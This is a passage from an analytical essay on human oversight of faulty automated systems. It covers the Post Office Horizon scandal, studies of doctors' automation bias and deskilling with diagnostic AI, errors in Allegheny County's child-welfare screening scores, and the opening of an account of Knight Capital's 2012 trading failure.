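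Baroness Kidron supported a change but asked how people could contest an error without proper access to the system that had produced it (Parallel Parliament). Her question also applies to the amendment, which required court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. A defendant would still need disclosure of something like Fujitsu's error log to use that opportunity well.

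Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the managers, said the minister had given him the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He was willing to accept this but pointed out that it would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter requirements abroad. In Germany, for example, a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after the minister offered further discussions.

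### Convictions, compensation and individual responsibility

Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought cases against about 1,000 people, and courts convicted more than 700 branch managers, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Other counts put convictions closer to 1,000, partly because other public prosecutors brought some of the cases. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what they had suffered, as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

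The Court of Appeal heard 42 appeals together in 2021 and quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. It upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. Proceeding case by case would have taken years, so in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash hundreds of the remaining convictions at once. In March 2026, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the first case involving managers who had used an earlier program, Capture, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it.

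About 10,000 people are eligible to claim compensation. Many of them were never prosecuted but lost money or their contracts. The compensation schemes had awarded more than £1 billion by June 2025. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published that July, criticised long delays and the Post Office's adversarial attitude to claimants. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) sets out the inquiry's recommendation that the government define "full and fair" redress as what a civil court would award.

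Holding individuals at the Post Office and Fujitsu to account has taken much longer. On 30 November 2026, police said they were focusing on 15 suspects, out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They were still preparing the files that prosecutors will use to decide whether to charge anyone. Earlier in the year, the officer in charge, who has 135 investigators, had said he would need 210 to have the files ready by late 2027 or early 2028.

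The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has already found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Preventing another such case requires different remedies for these two groups. Employees who did not know needed access to Fujitsu's records and a duty to read them. Those who knew and kept quiet lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and more information would not have changed their conduct. On 8 July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months away because he must first give the people he criticises a chance to respond.

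## Doctors working with AI: detecting errors and keeping the skill to do so

Many Post Office branch managers noticed that Horizon's figures were wrong but had no way to challenge them. Doctors who use AI for diagnosis are usually free to reject its suggestions, so their ability to protect patients from its errors depends largely on recognising them. A recent experiment tested whether doctors would notice that an AI tool was failing. A study in Poland examined whether doctors who regularly used AI became worse at finding growths in the bowel without it.

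These problems correspond roughly to automation bias and deskilling. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where an overseer spots a bad output and decides whether to override it, from handover, where she takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits. Automation bias can undermine error detection even in a doctor with excellent hearing. Deskilling undermines handover as well, because a doctor who has lost the skill cannot do the work herself when the AI is unavailable.

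### A heart-sound tool that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

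The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers by hand to make it less reliable after every ten recordings. In the last ten, all its answers were wrong. The on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign of a problem.

| Recordings | AI's answers that were correct | Participants' final answers that were correct |
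|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60%, but below their unaided level |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50%, but below their unaided level |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, below their unaided level |

Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, so the researchers could measure their unaided accuracy. It did not change significantly over the experiment, so the fall from 81 to 58 per cent came mainly from the AI's bad advice, not from harder recordings or tired participants.

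In the last block, the AI's advice was always wrong, and participants rejected it 58 per cent of the time. But afterwards only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported the decline when asked directly about changes in the system. Many participants had thus overridden individual answers without concluding that the tool was broken. In a hospital, they would have protected some of their own patients but given nobody a reason to withdraw the tool.

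Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. Under the first, the doctor and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do at least as well as the doctor would alone. Participants missed the first standard while the AI was performing well and the second once it had deteriorated. A hospital that wants human review has to decide which standard it cares about, because a doctor who defers to a highly accurate system risks accepting its errors when it fails, and one who often overrules it will add errors while it works.

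### Why doctors doubted themselves

Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers during the experiment, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the system.

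Deferring to the AI can be reasonable when it is much more accurate than the doctor. Suppose a doctor classifies 75 of every 100 recordings correctly, the AI classifies 96 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 27 recordings, and the AI will be right about 24 of those. The doctor should therefore usually defer, as long as she has reason to believe the 96 per cent figure. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60 per cent, they will disagree about 45 recordings and she will be right about 30 of them, so the same habit of deferring will do harm.

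She would have trouble noticing the change within ten recordings. With an AI that is 90 per cent accurate, this doctor can expect to disagree three times in ten cases. At 60 per cent she can expect four or five disagreements, which she could easily blame on a few difficult recordings. But when the AI is always wrong, she can expect seven or eight. Even so, only 3 of the 24 participants who judged first, and could have counted their disagreements, mentioned the decline unprompted.

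A hospital can keep that count for all its doctors at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, much as each Post Office manager saw only one branch, so they could not judge the error rate across a hospital.

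Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share accountability with doctors, since they can use monitoring tools to track a system's performance across many patients. Sánchez points out that a doctor may currently be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one. He cites an opinion article from September 2026 which says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

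### How far the heart-sound result applies

The task was artificial in that participants could not examine the patient or look at other test results, either of which might have exposed the AI's mistake. The steps of the task also included no feedback on the true diagnosis, whereas a doctor in a clinic may learn from a later scan that the AI was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues reply that clinical practice also brings fatigue, time pressure and competing demands, and that real malfunctions may be subtler than a tool that gets everything wrong. They accept that they cannot say how much of the result in the last block came from the wrong answers and how much from the mismatch between sound and picture.

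Another objection is that so many participants were students. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis accounting for work experience and self-rated listening skill. This does little to answer the objection, because with only 11 experienced doctors the experiment could have missed a real advantage of experience. The experiment is better evidence about the junior staff who might use such a tool than about cardiologists.

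A working tool may also be well worth having. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study of 357 patients at risk of heart disease in which an AI-enabled stethoscope helped primary care providers detect 92.3 per cent of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2 per cent for an ordinary stethoscope. Few hospitals would give up a gain that large just because the tool might one day fail, but they would have good reason to monitor it for failure.

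### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The EDPS recommends that people record their own judgement first. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help their participants.

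Across the experiment, participants who judged first were no more accurate in their final answers than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block they were less accurate, at 52 per cent against 65 per cent. That difference is uncertain, since the published averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment does not support the idea that writing down an answer makes people defend it, since many participants formed a correct judgement and then abandoned it.

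*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders in a harder task. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases, proposing diagnoses and next steps. The researchers had instructed GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, to analyse each case, compare its reasoning with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they judged first and then consulted the AI, and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would affect a patient most directly.

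Everett and colleagues also found a problem with using an AI system for a second opinion. When the doctor entered her diagnoses first, all three reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48 per cent of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, its analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in only 3 per cent. Agreement may be worth little as confirmation when the AI already had the doctor's answer. A hospital could avoid this by withholding her answer from the system until both have finished.

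Judging first may still be worthwhile. Schlicker and colleagues say that it takes extra time but may preserve diagnostic skill, because doctors keep practising. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, similarly recommend that doctors compare what they hear through the stethoscope with the AI's interpretation to sharpen their own hearing. Neither proposal has direct evidence to support it, and an experiment lasting 40 recordings could not provide any.

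### Finding growths with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI tools help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

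Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. As part of another trial, the tool then switched on automatically on randomly chosen days and was off on the others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with examinations from the three months before the tool arrived. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after its arrival to give doctors time to get used to it.

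The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI.

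On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, no higher than before the doctors had any AI. AI seems to help only when that rate is compared with the 22.4 per cent on days without AI after the tool's introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group may have been relying on AI in their other examinations.

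Other measures are less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The study provides no evidence that doctors overlooked more advanced adenomas, though these were rare enough that it could have missed a modest change.

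### Workload, patients and lapses of attention

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Workload is the most serious alternative. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and examinations at the four centres rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Doctors who hurry find fewer growths, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but their statistical adjustment accounts for neither.

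Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Differences in why patients came are harder to rule out, because the reason was unknown for 37 per cent of them.

Regression to the mean could also have played a part. A centre that finds unusually many adenomas in one quarter, partly by luck, will probably find fewer in the next. Consistent with this, the rate fell most at the two centres where it was initially highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. But it fell at all four centres, and regression to the mean alone should have raised it at those with low initial rates.

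Budzyń and colleagues doubt that the doctors' skills simply drifted over time, because such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. This is reasonable, but it also counts against the word "deskilling" in their title. If 27 years of experience (the average in the study) make a doctor's skill so stable, it is hard to see how a few months of working with AI on some days could erode it. A lapse of attention seems more likely. The researchers suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

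A doctor who has lost the ability to recognise a flat growth needs retraining, whereas one who has fallen into the habit of waiting for the AI's marker may need only a reminder that the AI is off. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably. They think doctors shift their effort to tasks the AI does not do, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall, and that this becomes dangerous only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skill disappear. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it.

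Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to these and other letters by describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. That description is fair for a single observational study, but many people have cited the study as proof that AI deskills doctors.

### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

Sánchez, who searched the literature in July and August 2026, found direct evidence on skill loss only in the Polish study. But in June, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had published a trial on the question, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. In the trial, thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took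 it away.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI. Of the six experienced doctors, three found more than before and three found less. AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

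The two studies may not contradict each other. The doctors in Poland used AI on some days but not others, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the decline may fade once doctors no longer have AI to rely on. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors had become less attentive. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could not detect a decline limited to those polyps.

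The trial was also too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The last-phase results for the inexperienced doctors come mainly from four people. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI held up over three years, but point out that it has the same weakness.

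Neither study provides much evidence about beginners, who may never acquire the skill, a risk that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A trainee who has used AI from her first day has no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers would have to compare her with trainees who learned without it.

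### When AI makes doctors better

Large trials show that AI can improve detection. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. Their reading workload was also 44 per cent lower. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which readers may have overlooked, were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial did not test AI alone, so it does not show whether radiologists using AI did better than AI would have done without them.

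Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when people and AI together outperform either alone. None of the trials discussed here demonstrates synergy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors with AI did better than doctors without, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent on average, slightly though not significantly above both groups. In an earlier trial with the same kind of cases, access to GPT-4 gave doctors no significant benefit: they scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Everett and colleagues used a similar model but had it critique the doctor's reasoning, so the comparison suggests that the design of the collaboration matters.

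Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because its findings on images are easier to check. A radiologist can look at a spot that a tool marks on a scan and judge it herself, but to check a proposed diagnosis, she has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one. Errors are therefore easier to catch when an overseer can check the output quickly.

In a small experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent when they worked unaided and 39 per cent when they had the AI. The researchers deliberately included unusually many of these errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary screening. The result still suggests that doctors treat the absence of a marker as evidence against cancer, and requiring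 them to verify every marker would not help them find the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

Training doctors about AI does not reliably protect them either. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted it and that those exposed to the flawed advice had significantly lower reasoning scores. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that doctors can be misled despite holding a course certificate, which a hospital might offer as evidence of competence under the EU's AI Act.

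### Threshold or gradual decline

None of this evidence shows the sudden collapse that Lin and colleagues predict when understanding falls below their Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Schlicker and colleagues varied the AI's reliability, not the doctors' understanding, so their experiment cannot show how much understanding is enough. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, so their study cannot show whether the fall between them was gradual or sudden.

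An experiment that Sánchez also reviews compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. They rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, every group rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, this fell to 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 per cent for moderately experienced ones and 46 per cent even for the very experienced.

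That pattern looks more like a gradual change than a threshold, although three groups are too few to rule out a threshold somewhere between them, and years of experience are only a rough guide to understanding. To find a threshold, researchers would have to measure the same doctors' unaided skill repeatedly as they used AI, and test whether they caught planted errors within a fixed time. If Lin and colleagues are right, the share of errors caught should stay fairly steady as skill declines and then drop sharply. The Polish centres already had a tool that switched on and off at random, so a longer study of the same kind could supply the first of these measurements.

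## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: reviewers who caught wrong scores

Many participants in the heart-sound experiment gave up a correct judgement when an AI system contradicted it. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, faced a similar but unplanned test when a technical fault made their computers display wrong risk scores, often too low. They still sent investigators to many of the families whose risk the scores understated.

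### What the tool predicts and who decides

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When a teacher, relative or neighbour reports a concern about a child, a call screener has to recommend whether to investigate the family. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but the county can choose which reports of neglect to pursue, and it lacks the staff to pursue them all. A wrong decision can burden a family with an unnecessary investigation or leave a child in danger.

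The screener takes the call and can look up the family in a county database, which includes earlier child-welfare cases, criminal records and behavioural health data. After she enters the report, the tool displays a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20, without an explanation. She considers the score alongside everything else she knows.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version of the tool. It estimated each child's probability of being placed outside the home and probability of being reported again. It converted both estimates to the 20-point scale and displayed the highest result for any child on the call. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still recommend against investigating, but a supervisor had to approve. According to the Allegheny County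 Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years.

The score summarises a family's records and leaves out what the caller has just said. If a neighbour has found a toddler alone in the street, a low score can be correct and still be a poor guide. Screeners therefore had good reasons to depart from some correct scores as well as wrong ones.

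### A fault that erased family history

When the tool fetched a family's data during a call, the database sometimes returned zero instead of the true value. The model could then score a parent with three earlier reports as if there had been none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records if they opened the database themselves.

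Researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data, so they could compare the score screeners saw with the correct one. Suppose two calls were both shown with a score of 12, but one should have been an 18. Screeners who use other information will investigate the second kind of call more often, while those who simply follow the displayed score will investigate both kinds equally often. The fault made this comparison possible without deliberately showing false scores to hotline staff, which would have been unethical.

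De-Arteaga and colleagues made it with 11,802 calls, from the tool's introduction to December 2017, in which staff had a choice about whether to investigate:

| Comparison | Calls with a wrong score | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15: share investigated | Almost 60% where the score was too low | About 30% of other calls displaying 11–15 |
| Displayed score of 11–15: share of investigated families who then received services | More than half where the score was too low | 15% of other calls displaying 11–15 |
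| "Mandatory" label displayed: share investigated | 57% where the label was a mistake | 66% of all calls with the label |

Among the calls that should have carried the label, about the same share were investigated whatever score the screen displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), the same researchers counted the discrepancies in the data. Across 10,946 calls, the displayed score was too low in 53 per cent, too high in 24 per cent and exactly right in only 22 per cent. Of the 2,849 calls that should have carried the "mandatory" label, only 891 did. Most errors were small, however, and only 10 per cent of cases were off by more than five points. Some discrepancies arose because the facts changed after the call, for instance when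 staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. The screeners' tool was therefore usually roughly right, unlike the heart-sound system, which ended up wrong every time.

### Catching errors or ignoring the tool

A screener who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. She would investigate high-risk families because of what she read and heard, so her decisions would match the correct score better than the displayed one. The comparison alone therefore cannot show that anyone noticed a score was wrong.

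Some evidence suggests that the screeners used the tool. After it was introduced, the share of calls investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent among those that deserved the "mandatory" label, while the overall share stayed at about 45 per cent. But Fogliato and colleagues found that these high-risk calls were investigated equally often whether or not the label appeared. They suggest that most of these calls still displayed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. A screener who opened the database for that reason would find the history that the tool had missed.

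The study is good evidence that reviewers with their own information can resist a wrong output, but weaker evidence that they can tell when an output is wrong. A screener could have reached the right decision independently of the score, without spotting the error. This makes no difference to the child, but it affects what other organisations can learn from the case.

The fault also erased only certain kinds of history, so families with understated scores may have differed from other families in ways that even the corrected score did not capture. Fogliato and colleagues therefore compared calls with the same corrected score, taking account of the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Among the families investigated, the odds that the county offered services or reopened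 an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that investigators did not see the score, so their findings were not simply a response to it, and the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. The follow-up contains only 41 calls that carried the "mandatory" label by mistake, so the 57 per cent in the table would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and the difference from 66 per cent could easily be chance. In the follow-up's own analysis, mistaken labels seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but they saw a hint of automation bias. Screeners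 needed a supervisor's consent to reject the label but not to follow it, which may have contributed. They may also have feared leaving a child in danger more than troubling a family unnecessarily.

### What made correction possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success mainly to information that did not pass through the tool. The screeners had heard the caller, and they could read the records that the tool had misread. The benefits officer has no second source, so she could not do the same.

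The screeners also had time to use this information. Cheng and Chouldechova report that an average call took 25 to 35 minutes, from collecting information to completing the report for the supervisor. That is more than twenty times the benefits officer's 72 seconds.

The reviewers also had discretion in practice. About a third of the calls labelled "mandatory" did not lead to an investigation, so supervisors must have approved many exceptions.

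Practice from before the tool may have helped, since many screeners had learned to interpret the records without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool arrived, with junior ones, who had started later. The junior screeners followed the scores more closely, but there was no evidence that they compensated less well for the fault. This is mildly reassuring for organisations whose experienced staff are leaving. Earlier practice may still be necessary, however, because the junior screeners worked in an office where some colleagues could still do the job without a score. The study could not separate the effects of information, time, discretion and practice, since the screeners had all of them to some degree.

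Screeners knew enough about the families to correct individual decisions without knowing much about the algorithm. Staff had attended a three-hour training session, but a study summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that screeners received minimal information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They played a kind of game together to learn more about how it behaved.

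Catching wrong scores was not enough to find the fault, which lasted for two and a half years. Because the tool did not display its inputs, a screener could not see that it had counted zero earlier reports for a family with three. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the problem, but warn that screeners might have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners normally never learned what happened to a family after their recommendation. A screener who disagreed with a score therefore could not learn from later results whether she or the tool had been right.

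The approval rule made it routine to escalate individual calls, but nobody was responsible for looking for a pattern across them. An automatic comparison of the tool's inputs with the database could have found the false zeros even if nobody suspected a fault. The county eventually discovered the fault, and researchers were able to publish what had happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise this openness as uncommon, and the Post Office's resistance to disclosing Horizon's error log shows why it matters.

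### Racial disparities and the pull of the default

Reviewers who can correct a tool's errors can also introduce their own bias. Fogliato and colleagues found that before the tool arrived, staff investigated 68 per cent of calls involving Black children and 59 per cent of other calls. Afterwards the figures were 62 and 53 per cent, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. If the county had simply investigated the families with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. Staff thus kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) criticised the tool in 2023. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the ACLU's analysis linked the tool to more investigations of Black families and to higher scores for households with disabled residents.

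Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 79,725 calls between 2010 and 2019. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9, and by 6 points, from about 9, in the highest-risk group. They also found that the rate of missed cases, meaning children whom the county did not investigate but placed in foster care within six months, fell by 22 per cent for calls involving White children and by 11 per cent for those involving Black children. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool and still work with the county, which is a reason for caution. Their yearly figures also show the overall gap falling sharply and then widening again, though the improvement lasted in the highest-risk group.

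The longer period and different methods may explain why they found a reduction and Fogliato and colleagues did not. They attribute much of the improvement to the default for high-risk calls, which made screeners' decisions more consistent, and this complicates the case for discretion. Pressure to agree with the default can reduce a screener's bias, but it can also lead her to accept a mistaken label. A county could try to limit both problems by keeping the default and having someone check a sample of the decisions that follow it, as well as those that depart from it.

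### The tool today and newer field studies

The county replaced the original model in November 2018 and has updated it since. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a later version that shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number for the highest-risk calls. The county investigates these calls by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. Some low-risk calls carry a recommendation not to investigate, which screeners can reject without approval. Hiding the number may stop screeners from reading too much into the difference between an 18 and a 20, but it also gives them less to question. The county still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services says on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about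 race.

Newer trials suggest that staff can benefit from such scores without being bound by them. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where some supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors kept their discretion, and racial disparities did not widen.

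Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in another American county, with 4,681 referrals and a tool similar to Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score but did not have to follow it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose cases went to teams with access to the score, although those teams investigated no more families overall. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This would be the synergy that the medical trials failed to demonstrate, but the estimate rests on a simulation, because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide by itself.

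Neither trial had a known fault, so neither can repeat the Allegheny comparison. A study of recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, shows why resistance to a score is not always a sign of good oversight. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions of 207 referrals, some by teams with access to a newly introduced tool. Those teams discussed each referral before looking at the score, and the study found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

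Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own judgment without question. When a score differed from their judgment, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past. Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool's data did not include the current allegation. Others were guesses by people who did not know which records the tool used. A team that treats every disagreement as the tool's mistake will resist correct scores as well as wrong ones.

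## Knight Capital's trading failure: warnings that nobody recognised as a reason to stop

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Unlike Allegheny County's call screeners, who could look beyond a wrong score before anyone acted on it, Knight's staff were still looking for the cause while losses mounted. Staff had received automated emails about the fault before trading began, and senior staff noticed something unusual as soon as the market opened. But the firm had never decided what should make them disconnect the system.

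Knight accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in shares listed in the United States. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### An old function on the eighth server

Knight's order router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each, and it had to stop once it had bought 1,000. Power Peg, an older function of the router, stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test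 Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it was switched on, however many shares it had already bought.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a setting that determines which function the router runs. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, so the flag still switched on Power Peg there. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

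### From the first email to the halt

The times below come from the SEC's order and two newspaper reports. In *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced compared trading volume on the exchange with the average of the previous seven days. The Wall Street Journal described the exchange's calls to Knight in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

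| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts to send emails that mention the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers process the new orders correctly, but the eighth sends child orders without stopping. Senior staff see a large position building up in an internal account. |
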